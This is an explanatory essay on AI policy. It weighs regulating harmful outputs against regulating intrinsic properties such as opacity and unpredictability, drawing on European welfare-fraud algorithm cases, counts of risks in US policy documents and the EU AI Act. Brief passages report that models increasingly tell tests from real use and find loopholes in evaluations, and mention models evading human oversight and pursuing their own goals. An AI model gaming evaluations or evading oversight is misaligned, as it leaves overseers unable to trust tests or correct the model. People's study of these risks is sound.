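# Whether AI policy should put harmful outputs or intrinsic technical risks first

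## Harmful outputs and intrinsic technical risks

AI policy consists of the laws, standards and guidelines that govern how people build and use artificial intelligence. Policymakers can focus on harmful outputs, as when a lender's software rejects applicants because of their race or a chatbot reveals someone's medical history. They can also focus on intrinsic technical risks: a system may be hard to predict or understand, whether or not it has hurt anyone yet.

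*AI-Related Risk* (Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati, 2024) adopts the OECD definition of an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. A harmful output is a prediction, decision, piece of content or action by such a system that injures someone or infringes a right. An intrinsic property is a feature of the system itself that exists before any particular use or harm. The two properties that dominate the debate are opacity and unpredictability. Opacity means that people cannot find out why a system produced a given output. Unpredictability means that developers and users cannot reliably say in advance how a system will behave in a new situation. *Overview of Risk Assessment and Management for Intelligent Systems* (Irigoyen, Daza and colleagues, 2026) notes that most classifications of AI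 risk separate technical from non-technical risks, and cites earlier work arguing that ordinary software risk management does not deal adequately with opacity or unpredictability.

Some people think AI policy should mainly target uses, decisions and harms, whatever technology produces them (the outputs-first view). Others think it should mainly target features of the technology, such as unpredictability and opacity, before harm appears (the properties-first view). A combined approach would cover both kinds of risk, chiefly through duties on the organisations that build and deploy AI.

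### From a property to a harm

An opaque model on a disconnected computer does not deny anyone a benefit. It can do harm only if someone uses it, that use reaches a person, and that person is vulnerable to harm from it.

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal shows the whole chain from a system's technical properties to its outputs to harm. The Dutch authorities used an algorithm to look for fraud among families who claimed help with childcare costs. According to Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021), the system adapted itself over time from experience, with no meaningful human oversight. A system with this technical property produced outputs that flagged non-Dutch nationals as possible fraudsters more often than Dutch nationals. Officials then acted on the flags, and families who could not pay their rent or mortgage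 lost their homes. Some marriages broke up under the strain.

Zanotti and colleagues describe AI risk using three terms from research on natural disasters. A hazard is a source of potential harm, exposure is who or what it could reach, and vulnerability is how badly it would affect them. For a volcano, the hazard is the eruption, the exposure is the number of people and buildings nearby, and the vulnerability depends on things like shelters and evacuation plans. There is risk only where all three are present. The European Union's AI Act defines risk more simply, as the probability of harm combined with its severity. Zanotti and colleagues find this definition too simple because it gives regulators little help in deciding where to intervene.

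Hazard, exposure and vulnerability contribute differently to the risk of different AI systems. Software that looks for skin cancer carries a high hazard because a missed tumour can kill. A system that recommends videos does little damage to any one viewer, but it reaches nearly everyone on a popular platform, so exposure makes up most of the risk. A social robot in a care home reaches few people and seldom does anything worse than misread a mood, but the residents' vulnerability is a concern.

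In these terms, an intrinsic property belongs to the hazard. It may cause the hazard or make its size hard to estimate. Exposure and vulnerability depend mostly on the people and institutions around the system. Two agencies could use the same fraud model with very different results if one sent flagged claimants a letter and the other stopped their payments at once. A government can act on each part of the risk. It can ban a use, as several countries banned asbestos. It can also limit who comes into contact with the system, or protect those who do, for instance by continuing to pay benefits during an inquiry.

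### Why people cannot find out the reasons

The most obvious cause of opacity is secrecy. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, spent three years asking the Swedish Social Insurance Agency about the models it used to select benefit claims for investigation. According to *How we tested outcome data against six different statistical fairness definitions*, the agency refused to disclose even how many people a model had flagged, because it said fraudsters could exploit the answer. When the journalists tested the agency by requesting information it had already published in its annual reports, it called that confidential too. Companies have commercial motives for secrecy, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that AI developers have incentives to keep important information proprietary. A legal duty to disclose can remove this kind of opacity.

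Disclosure helps little if the reader lacks the expertise to use it. *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, by Lighthouse Reports, describes how the city, unlike the Swedish agency, promptly handed over code and documents for a welfare model it was developing. Lighthouse Reports' specialists still spent eight months testing the model. A claimant with no training in statistics would learn almost nothing from the same files, and neither would most caseworkers or judges. Independent auditors and plain-language summaries can help these readers.

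Complexity is a harder obstacle because it can prevent even experts with full access from understanding a model. A large modern model computes its output from billions of learned numbers, and hardly any of them corresponds to a reason a person would recognise. The inner workings of such models remain poorly understood, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Greater openness does not solve this, so developers have to choose a simpler model or wait for better research methods.

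Policy documents often treat interpretability and explainability as the same thing. Interpretability is how well someone who examines a model's internal workings can understand them. Explainability is how well someone can give a person reasons for an output in terms that person can use. An engineer might trace every calculation in a model and still be unable to tell a claimant which fact to dispute. Amsterdam tried to secure both by choosing an Explainable Boosting Machine, a technique that lets staff see how each input affects the score, and limiting it to 15 inputs. Lighthouse Reports (2023) obtained enough access to examine the workings of Rotterdam's fraud model and found that it used 315 inputs, including age, gender and language skills.

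### Why behaviour is hard to predict

Some unpredictability is deliberate. A chatbot usually picks each next fragment of text at random from a list of likely ones, so the same question can produce different replies. Bagehorn, Brimijoin and colleagues (2025), in *AI Risk Atlas*, list this non-determinism among the factors that brought new risks with generative models, which produce text or images. If a chatbot gives the wrong answer to a question about benefits once in every hundred attempts, a tester who asks only once has a 99% chance of missing the fault. Repeated testing can at least measure this kind of uncertainty.

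Robustness is a system's ability to keep performing correctly when inputs or conditions change. A model learns from past cases and may fail when new cases differ from them. In Amsterdam, the developers trained their model on past investigations, more than half of which were labeled "investigation worthy". Among welfare recipients at large, the city's human screening had flagged only about 7%. The model flagged too many people when the city tried it on all incoming applications in the summer of 2023, which Lighthouse Reports found unsurprising given the mismatch.

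Zanotti and colleagues also point out that large language models, once in use, show abilities that their developers could not foresee during training. For example, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and find loopholes in evaluations. Good behaviour in a test is therefore weaker evidence that a model will behave well elsewhere.

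Opacity and unpredictability often occur together, but either can exist alone. A secret scoring formula may give the same claimant the same score every time. A public lottery is fully transparent, but nobody can predict who will win. Amsterdam's model was designed to be explainable, but its performance in the pilot still surprised its developers.

### Systems with one task and systems with many

How far anyone can foresee the harm a system might cause depends on what the system is for. A task-specific system does one defined job, such as scoring loan applications. Its developer knows roughly who will be exposed and what a mistake will look like, and can test for that mistake. A general-purpose model can serve many uses that its developer did not choose. Chatbots are the familiar example, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* also includes models that predict the structure of biological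 molecules, since researchers can adapt them to many tasks.

The same language model may draft a letter and suggest a diagnosis. Zanotti and colleagues call such models multi-hazard systems because their errors and opportunities for misuse differ between applications. They add that no one can reduce a hazard before it has been specified. A regulator can still keep the model out of settings where mistakes are grave, or have the developer release it to a small number of users first. They concede that a limited release can miss risks that appear only when a great many people use the system. Use can also grow quickly, as it did when ChatGPT reached a million users in five days.

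### A worked example: screening benefit claims

A single task-specific system at a benefit agency can illustrate both kinds of risk, and agencies already use such systems. In October 2026, the UK's Department for Work and Pensions told Parliament in a written answer, *Social Security Benefits* (2026), that it does not use AI to refer claims directly for fraud investigation. The following month, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported that the department was testing a model to identify claims for review, with staff making every decision.

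Imagine a detector that screens 10,000 claimants. Of these, 9,800 are honest and 200 are not. The honest claimants fall into two groups of 4,900, which might be men and women, or citizens and foreigners. The measure that matters here is the false-positive rate, the share of honest people whom the detector wrongly flags:

false-positive rate = honest people flagged ÷ all honest people

If the false positive rate is 3% in group A and 7% in group B, the detector wrongly flags 147 people in the first group and 343 in the second, or 490 in total. Even if it caught all 200 dishonest claimants, most of the people it flagged would be honest, because honest claimants far outnumber dishonest ones.

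An auditor can find the gap without examining the system's internals, using records of whom the detector flagged, which group each person belongs to, and who turned out to be honest. A random sample of claims helps with the last of these because it shows how often each group makes mistakes. In Sweden, Lighthouse Reports obtained this kind of evidence through the agency's supervisor, in records of 6,129 investigations into a parental benefit from 2017. The agency had picked 1,047 cases at random, and its model had picked the rest. Among people who had made no mistake, women were more than 1.7 times as likely as men to be wrongly flagged, and people of foreign background were 2.4 times as likely as those of Swedish background. The hypothetical rates of 3% and 7% differ by a similar ratio.

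Nobody outside the Swedish welfare agency had seen the system's code, but the findings still had consequences. Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends 'discriminatory' AI model* reported that they prompted the country's data protection authority to open an inspection in June 2025, and that the welfare agency took the system out of use during the inspection.

The auditor has to decide what to count. Suppose 40 of the 200 dishonest claimants are in group A and 160 are in group B, and the detector catches three-quarters of those in each group.

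| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Honest claimants | 4,900 | 4,900 |
| Honest claimants flagged | 147 (3%) | 343 (7%) |
| Dishonest claimants flagged | 30 | 120 |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 83% | 74% |

An honest person in group B is more than twice as likely to come under suspicion as an honest person in group A, but a flag on someone in group A is more likely to be wrong. Amsterdam's first model showed the same pattern. Among applicants who had done nothing to warrant investigation, it flagged 43.88% of the non-Dutch and 25.86% of the Dutch. But 39.60% of its flags on Dutch applicants were wrong, compared with 33.33% of its flags on non-Dutch applicants. Lighthouse Reports stresses that this conflict is mathematical, because closing the gap on one measure widens it on another when groups differ in their true rate of problem cases. Choosing between the measures would still require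 a value judgment even with access to the code.

Auditors also cannot explain individual cases from outputs alone. At group A's rate, the detector would have wrongly flagged 147 members of group B instead of 343. The auditor can attribute the 196 extra flags to the gap between the groups, but cannot identify the 196 people. A particular woman in group B may have been flagged because of something that correlates with her group, or because of a payslip that would have got anyone flagged. The Swedish audit stopped at this point because the agency withheld the model's code and its list of inputs. In Rotterdam, Lighthouse Reports could examine all the input variables and the design choices behind them.

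The auditor also cannot tell from one year's figures whether the gap will persist. Amsterdam's developers found that their first model was biased against applicants with a migration background, and they reweighted the training data to correct this. Most of the gap disappeared on the test data, and the city's entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register recorded favourable results on almost all sensitive characteristics. In the 2023 pilot, however, the bias reversed. The model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. The city shelved the project that November. Lighthouse Reports traced the excess of flags to a threshold that was too low, but it found no such simple cause for the reversal. The case counts against relying on past outputs, and it also casts some doubt on the idea that an explainable design makes a system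 predictable.

### Where the line blurs

Bias can be classed as both a harmful output and an intrinsic technical risk. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) defines it as systematic errors that result in unfair outcomes for certain people, and traces those errors to training data or to the objectives that developers set. The errors and their origins sound like properties of the system, while the unfair outcomes are harmful outputs. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026), which sorts 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks, has the same difficulty. It puts discrimination and privacy in different domains from lack of robustness and lack of transparency. But its entry for unequal performance across groups, under discrimination, mentions design decisions and biased training data as causes, and it allows one risk to belong to several domains. Bagehorn and colleagues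 list hallucination, the fabrication of facts by a model, as an output risk in the robustness category.

Amsterdam's experience suggests that a model's bias depends partly on the cases it assesses. The corrected model treated the groups almost equally on one set of applications and unequally on another, so an engineer could not have found the bias by examining the model alone. A workable convention is to class skewed data or a badly chosen objective as a property of the system, and wrongly flagging some groups more often than others as a harmful output.

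People also dispute the point at which an output becomes harmful. The Swedish agency argued that wrongful selection is no disadvantage, because a human investigator always makes the final decision. That argument is hard to reconcile with the practice in Amsterdam, where investigators may demand a claimant's bank statements, summon the claimant to a meeting and visit the home before anyone has made a decision.

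Opacity can also become a harm. Where the law entitles people to reasons for a decision, an agency that cannot provide those reasons infringes a right, which is a harm by the definition above even if the decision is correct. In the benefit example, all 640 people the detector flagged could make this complaint, including the 150 who were dishonest.

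## How often policy documents mention each kind of risk

Researchers who counted mentions of risks in US policy documents found that federal documents mention technical weaknesses more often than discrimination or toxic content. Reports from state committees mention discrimination most often, with opacity close behind. These counts only partly support the common view that governments concentrate on harm to people and neglect the weaknesses of the technology. *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024), which compares a smaller set of government and company policies, reflects that view when it describes governments' lists of risks as broad and centred on societal concerns.

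### Federal documents in the United States

*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) examines 684 federal documents, including bills, laws, executive orders and agency guidance. Each had its last major activity, such as its proposal or enactment, between January 2020 and January 20, 2026. The documents come from AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) maintains.

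The study uses the 24 risk categories of the AI Risk Repository. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored each document from 1 to 3 in each category. A score of 1 means the document does not mention the risk, 2 means it mentions the risk in no more than a few sentences and gives no specific measures, and 3 means it sets out clear measures against the risk, usually in at least a paragraph. Only discussion of the risk itself counts, so a bill that creates an oversight board scores 1 for governance failure unless it also explains how oversight could fail.

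Of the 684 documents, 332 mention security weaknesses in AI systems, 261 mention lack of robustness and 163 mention opacity. Only 87 mention discrimination, and 38 mention toxic content. These figures suggest that, contrary to the common view, policy documents mention technical risks more often than harmful outputs, but there are exceptions. Privacy breaches appear in 184 documents, more than opacity, and fraud appears in 160. The technical risk that AI systems will pursue goals that conflict with human ones appears in only 38.

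The federal government's responsibilities probably explain part of the pattern. National security comes up in 415 of the documents and public administration in 392. A military that buys software needs it to withstand attack and keep working in unfamiliar conditions, and worries less about offensive language. Hung and colleagues add that privacy and system security fit categories that regulators already know how to handle.

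### Brief mentions and detailed measures

A document can name a risk and do nothing about it. Hung and colleagues therefore use two measures:

breadth = documents that mention the risk ÷ all 684 documents

depth = documents with detailed measures ÷ documents that mention the risk

Opacity has a breadth of 24% (163 of 684) and a depth of 44% (72 of 163). Security weaknesses have about twice the breadth (49%) but half the depth (22%). Some documents that mention them tell an agency to draw up a security management plan but give no criteria for judging whether it works. Detailed rules about opacity may be easier to write because legislators can require an organisation to disclose information without first settling a technical question.

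Harmful outputs rank higher when risks are ordered by depth, the share of federal documents mentioning a risk that also set out detailed measures for it. Toxic content ranks first of all 24 categories, at 45%, and discrimination reaches 43%, nearly twice the figure for security. But toxic content's figure is based on 17 documents, and technical weaknesses still lead in the number of documents with detailed measures: 73 for security, 72 for opacity and 71 for robustness, compared with 37 for discrimination. Security's lead over discrimination is about two to one on this count, down from almost four to one in mentions.

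No risk has a depth above 50%. Most federal documents that mention any given risk offer only a few sentences about it.

### State committees

State governments tend to write about AI with public services, jobs, schools and hospitals in mind. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) found that 31 states had set up committees to study AI and that 18 had published reports of 5 to 100 pages. The researchers coded every explicit statement of a risk, however short, so they counted a warning that personal data might leak but not the statement that "data privacy is important". One researcher then matched each risk to the categories of the AI Risk Repository, which allows a rough comparison with the federal figures.

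| Risk | Federal documents that mention it | Of those, documents with detailed measures | State reports that mention it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security weaknesses | 332 (49%) | 73 (22%) | 16% |
| Lack of robustness | 261 (38%) | 71 (27%) | 22% |
| Opacity | 163 (24%) | 72 (44%) | 50% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 123 (18%) | 40 (33%) | 11% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 38 (6%) | 10 (26%) | 0% |
| Privacy breaches | 184 (27%) | 48 (26%) | 44% |
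| False or misleading information | 91 (13%) | 25 (27%) | 44% |
| Discrimination | 87 (13%) | 37 (43%) | 61% |
| Unequal performance across groups | 84 (12%) | 32 (38%) | 50% |
| Toxic content | 38 (6%) | 17 (45%) | 27% |

The state reports mention discrimination most often (61%), followed by opacity (50%). There are so few reports that this gap is a difference of only two. The gap disappears when risks are sorted into the repository's broader groups. 61% of the reports mention at least one risk of discrimination or toxicity, and the same share mention at least one failure or limitation of AI systems.

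The committees raised some technical properties more often than others. Only 22% of their reports mention lack of robustness and none mentions AI pursuing its own goals, compared with 56% and 48% of the research literature behind the repository. Opacity appears more often in the reports (50%) than in the literature (33%). The literature is a demanding comparison, because the repository's compilers chose sources that contained lists of risks. Vermont's report dates from 2020 and most of the others from 2023 to 2025, so the same committees might mention AI pursuing its own goals if they were writing now.

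Migineishvili and colleagues found that the reports often treated opacity as a gateway risk, one that lets other harms happen. A caseworker who cannot find out why a system gave a claimant a high score is less likely to notice that the score depends on something closely tied to ethnicity. The caseworker also has no good way to know when to overrule the system, and may come to rely on it too much. Many committees therefore recommended transparency as a remedy for bias.

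A committee that wants transparency for this reason is worried about a harmful output, but its report is counted as mentioning an intrinsic property. The high figure for opacity is therefore weak evidence that states put intrinsic properties first. The gateway argument is also limited, because Lighthouse Reports measured the gap between groups in Sweden without seeing the model's code.

### The wider mapping by MIT and CSET

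The federal scores come from a larger project by researchers at the MIT AI Risk Initiative and CSET to classify everything in AGORA. *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (Mylius, Slattery and colleagues, 2025) reported a pilot with more than 950 documents. According to CSET, the team first compared five language models with six human reviewers on six documents, then chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 to classify the rest. The most covered risks in the pilot were governance failure, security weaknesses and opacity.

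CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026) records that the team had expanded the collection to more than 1,000 documents by April 2026. In results for about 1,000 documents, the MIT AI Risk Initiative lists the five most covered risks as security weaknesses, governance failure, lack of robustness, privacy breaches and opacity. The five least covered are the welfare of AI systems, risks from interacting AI agents, the devaluation of human work, concentration of power and environmental harm. The wider mapping and the federal study agree closely, but they are not independent because they use the same archive and classification model.

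Contrary to the common view, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map* concludes that legislators are willing to put attention and resources into the safety of models rather than into risks centred on people. This goes further than the figures allow, because privacy, which is plainly about people, is among the most covered risks. Elsewhere the MIT AI Risk Initiative gives more cautious explanations, such as that some topics have had longer to mature in policy debate, or that technical and legal frameworks for handling them already exist.

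### Counts outside the United States

No study of comparable size applies the same categories to another country's documents. *AIR 2024* covers the European Union, the United States and China, but includes only eight government policies. Its researchers read every line themselves because they feared language models would invent content. From these policies and 16 company policies, they identified 314 specific risks and grouped them into 45 broader categories. The categories common to all three jurisdictions include automated decision-making, privacy violations and discrimination, which fits the claim that governments put societal concerns first.

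The study's categories, however, make such a result likely. Only six of the 45 concern systems and their operation, three about security and three about misuse, such as relying on AI for advice in heavily regulated industries. Opacity and lack of robustness are not among the six. The researchers were looking for uses and content that governments and companies restrict, and requiring a system to be understandable does not restrict any particular use.

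*Uncovering AI Governance Themes in EU Policies using BERTopic and Thematic Analysis* (Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues, 2025) studied eight European Union documents from 2019 to 2025. Topic modelling software sorted sentences with similar content into 227 groups. About 14% of the groups were too incoherent to label, and experts derived 100 themes from the rest. Before the AI Act, the documents focused on ethical AI, data governance and risks to vulnerable groups. Afterwards, they emphasised enforcement, documentation and risk assessment, and gave less attention to environmental effects and the future of work. Data protection was prominent throughout.

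These themes don't separate outputs from properties, since a company's documentation, for example, may describe how a model works, whom it might harm, or both. The same difficulty affects *Post-GPT Policy* (Kajava, Öhman and colleagues, 2025), which used language-processing software and close reading to study EU policy documents and media articles. It found an emphasis on cybersecurity, unequal access to computing power, education about AI and the effects of risks at large scale. The prominence of security, at least, matches the American counts.

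### Earlier counts

Similar counts go back to the ethics guidelines that governments, companies and campaign groups published in the late 2010s. *Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a survey of 84 such documents, found transparency in 73, justice and fairness in 68, and privacy in 47. An early version of Hagendorff's *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) compared a smaller set and found fairness more often than transparency, in 17 guidelines against 15. Hagendorff's later figures, summarised in the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* (2022), cover 22 guidelines and put fairness at 82% and transparency at 73%. Both surveys found each of these two principles in most guidelines.

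The 2019 figure for opacity (87% of documents) and the current one (24% of federal documents) measure different things, so the drop doesn't show that interest in opacity has collapsed. The older surveys counted principles that guidelines endorsed, even in a single sentence saying that AI should be transparent, whereas the newer studies require a document to address the risk. Endorsing a principle also takes little effort. Only one of Hagendorff's 22 guidelines included notes on how to apply the principles technically, and those notes were brief.

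The word "transparency" also covers more than opacity. The survey of 84 guidelines counted explainability and interpretability under that heading, along with communication and disclosure in general. *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability* (O'Shaughnessy, 2023) describes policies ranging from precise duties to explain a decision to broad requirements for openness about models and data. Each counts as one mention of transparency, although a duty to explain might give a rejected borrower a useful reason, while a broad openness requirement might give them nothing useful.

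### Why the counts need careful reading

AGORA holds documents that deal directly with AI and typically leaves out general laws that also apply to it, which probably makes attention to harmful outputs look smaller than it is. A US lender that rejects people because of their race breaks the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, whatever software it uses, so Congress has less need to pass a new law about AI and lending. General privacy laws have the same effect. Fewer existing laws cover robustness, so it is more likely to need a document of its own. But AGORA's scope also hides some attention to technical risks. The 1974 act is the basis for a requirement that lenders give specific reasons for refusing credit, which protects against opacity, and AGORA leaves that out too.

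The archive is also mostly American, and much of it consists of proposals. Each document counts equally, whatever its length or importance, so a bill that never passed counts as much as a law in force. One section of an act on flood forecasting, included because it names AI as a possible research topic for a hydrology fellowship, counts as much as a major executive order.

Machine classification also introduces errors. The MIT AI Risk Initiative found that the model tends to classify documents as covering a risk when they only use governance language. The problem is worst for governance failure, and the Initiative warns readers not to rely on that category's high ranking. The same tendency could inflate the figures for opacity, since words like "transparent" and "accountable" are common in official documents, though nobody has measured by how much. The original comparison with human reviewers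 used only six documents, and the Initiative describes a systematic validation as still under way. Errors of a few percentage points could reorder risks with similar totals, but they could hardly close the gap between 261 documents on robustness and 87 on discrimination.

The choice of categories matters more. Suppose intrinsic properties include security weaknesses and everything the repository lists as a failure or limitation of AI systems, while harmful outputs include discrimination and toxicity, privacy breaches, misinformation and malicious use. The federal study then has 926 mentions of properties and 927 of outputs. (A document that names three risks adds three mentions, so the totals exceed the number of documents.) Moving unequal performance across groups to the properties, because of its technical causes, puts properties ahead by 1,010 to 843. But the repository's definition of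 security weaknesses includes the privacy breaches and unsafe outputs that result from them. Moving security weaknesses to the outputs from the original grouping puts outputs ahead by 1,259 to 594.

The state study has a similar problem on a smaller scale. Its researchers could assign one statement to several categories, and they listed under both discrimination and unequal performance a warning that biased training data leads to unequal outcomes. Neither entry shows that the warning was partly about a technical defect.

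A policy document can mention a risk without imposing a binding duty to address it. *AIR 2024* found 23 of its broader risk categories in the EU's AI Act and data protection law when it included the explanatory passages at the front of each, but only seven had mandatory requirements attached. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) sorts rules into four areas by type of duty, such as risk assessment or incident reporting. Japan and Kenya have general AI instruments in all four areas, but none of these instruments is legally binding.

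Franklin (2026), in *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern*, tried to distinguish mentioning a risk from acting on it by scoring 21 laws, policies and company frameworks on 29 kinds of risk. A document earned 1 point for only mentioning a risk, 2 for including some provisions to reduce it, and 3 for provisions with enforcement. The average score was 0.64. The scores are one person's judgments, but they suggest how much a count of mentions can overstate what documents do about a risk.

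## How the main laws and frameworks treat each kind of risk

The main AI laws often use one kind of risk to define which systems they cover and the other to define what they require. The European Union's AI Act covers systems mainly according to their use and the people they could hurt, then requires developers to make them accurate, robust and understandable. Laws in California, New York and Illinois cover models according to the amount of computing used to train them, but aim to prevent disasters such as a biological attack.

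| Law or framework | What brings an AI system under it | What it asks for | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | A use that threatens health, safety or rights | Accuracy, robustness, transparency, human oversight | Binding, but most duties start in December 2027 or later |
| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | Capabilities, presumed from training compute | Testing, risk reduction, incident reports, security | Binding |
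| Council of Europe convention | Possible interference with human rights, democracy or the rule of law | Risk assessment, safeguards, remedies | Binding on countries that ratify it |
| China's AI Safety Governance Framework | Either a technical flaw or a risky application | A countermeasure for each type of risk | Voluntary |
| California, New York and Illinois frontier laws | Mainly training compute and the developer's size | Published safety plans and incident reports, plus audits in Illinois | Binding |

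### High-risk systems in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act became law in 2024. It bans a few practices, including some kinds of social scoring, and puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because it is part of a product, such as a lift or a medical device, that already needs an outside safety check under EU law. It can also be high-risk because its purpose is on a list covering eight areas, including hiring, education, policing, migration and essential services.

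Opacity plays no part in this test. A system that a public authority uses to decide who is eligible for benefits is on the list even if staff can see how every input affects the result, while a music recommender that nobody can explain is not. When the European Commission adds uses within the eight areas, it must consider how severe the harm could be, how many people it could affect and whether they could avoid the outcome. It must also consider how far the system acts autonomously, so technical features have a small role.

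A system on the list is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it only does a narrow procedural task. This exemption also depends on effects on people. It never covers a system that profiles individuals, so an agency could not use it for a fraud detector that scored each claimant.

The duties, by contrast, mostly concern the system itself. The developer must examine the training data for bias, keep technical documentation, build in automatic logging and design the system so that people can oversee it. The system must also reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. A company whose hiring software failed on unfamiliar CVs could break these rules before the software had unfairly rejected anyone.

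The transparency duty requires that the organisation using the system be able to interpret its output and use it appropriately, but it does not require the developer to choose a model whose internal workings anyone can follow. The duty serves that organisation, not the people the organisation makes decisions about, though they may have a separate right to an explanation under Article 86.

Some duties concern effects on people. Public bodies, and some private companies, must assess how certain high-risk systems are likely to affect fundamental rights before using them. Developers must also cover foreseeable threats to health, safety and rights in their risk management.

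In the terms that Zanotti and colleagues borrowed from disaster research, the list of uses deals with exposure and vulnerability, while most of the duties are meant to reduce the hazard. Tying the high-risk duties to listed uses spares the developer of a harmless but opaque system a great deal of work. But the duties also don't apply to an unpredictable system if legislators did not foresee its use.

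### The Digital Omnibus

Companies were due to start complying with the duties for listed uses on August 2, 2026. The EU postponed them through the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the duties for listed uses now start on December 2, 2027, a delay of 16 months, and those for AI in regulated products start on August 2, 2028, a delay of a year.

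The same amendment added a ban on "nudification" apps, which make fake nude images of real people, and on AI-generated child sexual abuse material. The ban took effect in December 2026, according to the European Commission's announcement *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026).

The EU quickly banned a harmful output while delaying rules on accuracy and robustness. The delay also postpones the AI Act's main protection against harmful outputs in hiring, education and welfare, such as biased software rejecting a jobseeker, so it isn't clear evidence that the EU prefers to deal with outputs first.

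The two measures also differ in how much preparation they need. When the Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, it pointed out that the technical standards companies would use to comply were not ready. Developers need such standards to know how robust a medical system must be, but hardly need them to comply with a ban on selling apps that undress people in photographs. The amendment also kept the duties on general-purpose models, which depend on the models' capabilities. Repealing the accuracy and robustness rules would have been much stronger evidence of a preference for putting harmful outputs first.

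Even the ban concerns more than individual harmful images. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2025) describes how Grok, a chatbot built into the social network X, produced intimate images of people without their consent on a large scale. The paper treats this as a nearly perfect example of harm from combining a model with a platform. A regulator trying to prevent a repeat would have to look at both what the model can produce and how the platform spreads it.

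### General-purpose models in the EU

General-purpose models have too many uses for legislators to sort them by use. The AI Act requires developers of these models to keep documentation, with some exceptions for open-source models, and adds duties for models with "systemic risk". It ties systemic risk to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps).

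The law uses training compute, a technical measure, as a proxy for risk. Compute roughly indicates what a model can do, but it does not measure opacity or unpredictability, and making a large model easier to understand would not by itself exempt its developer from the extra duties. The Commission can also designate a model on other grounds, including how many businesses use it.

The Act reserves the word "systemic" for risks specific to the most advanced models, which Hacker and colleagues argue is too narrow. A small model built into critical infrastructure may do more damage than a large one that few people use, and far less advanced models can also produce discriminatory or made-up content on a large scale.

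They prefer how the EU's Digital Services Act identifies systemic risk. The law selects services by how many people use them rather than by technical power. It requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess risks from illegal content and threats to fundamental rights, elections, children and public well-being. One drawback for AI is that, before releasing a model, a developer knows how much compute it has used but not how many people will use the model.

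The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how developers can meet the extra duties, and signing it is voluntary. Its safety and security chapter separates risks from their sources. The sources include a model's capabilities, such as evading human oversight, and its behavioural tendencies, or propensities, such as unreliable performance. Another group includes a lack of explainability.

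The chapter then specifies four systemic risks that every developer following it must assess: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Only some of the listed sources lead naturally to one of these four risks.

| Source of risk in the Code | Type of source | Closest specified systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
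| Offensive cyber skills | Capability | Cyberattacks |
| Evading human oversight | Capability | Loss of control |
| Persuading or deceiving people | Capability | Harmful manipulation |
| Causing serious and persistent breaches of fundamental rights | Capability | None |
| Discriminatory bias | Propensity | None |
| Hallucination | Propensity | None |

Critics object that the four specified risks do not include risks to fundamental rights. In March 2025, members of the European Parliament who had helped negotiate the AI Act protested against a draft of the Code that let companies decide whether to assess several risks to rights and democracy. The final Code kept discriminatory bias as a source of risk but did not make discrimination a specified risk.

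The Code also requires developers to look for other systemic risks, and to consider threats to fundamental rights when they do. This is why CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by a Washington think tank, can count rights violations among the risks covered in the EU. A developer must always assess whether its model could help with a cyberattack, but it can decide for itself that a threat to rights is not systemic and stop assessing it.

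For each systemic risk it identifies, a developer following the Code has to test the model, compare the result with risk levels it set in advance, and add safeguards if the risk is too high. The developer then reports the results to the EU's AI Office. It therefore has to investigate the model's properties in some detail, but mainly to find out whether they could lead to a few very large harms.

### The Council of Europe and China

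The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its convention on AI for signature in September 2024. It covers the use and development of AI systems that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, but excludes national defence. Governments that ratify it must provide for risk assessments and remedies, and must consider whether some uses need a ban or a moratorium. They must also uphold principles that concern the technology, such as transparency and reliability, in order to protect people and institutions.

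A separate method called HUDERIA helps organisations assess these risks. The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Model* (2025) explains that the method is voluntary and has no legal effect, even as a guide to interpreting the convention. An assessor examines where an organisation will use a system, how developers built it and how staff will operate it, looking in each for factors that could make harm to rights more likely, wider in scope, larger in scale or harder to reverse.

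HUDERIA includes some intrinsic properties among its risk factors. If a system relies on techniques that nobody has validated for a similar purpose, the assessor treats this as a heightened risk. The organisation should then compensate, for instance with closer human oversight, an independent expert review or a supervised pilot. The assessor treats explainability and interpretability similarly.

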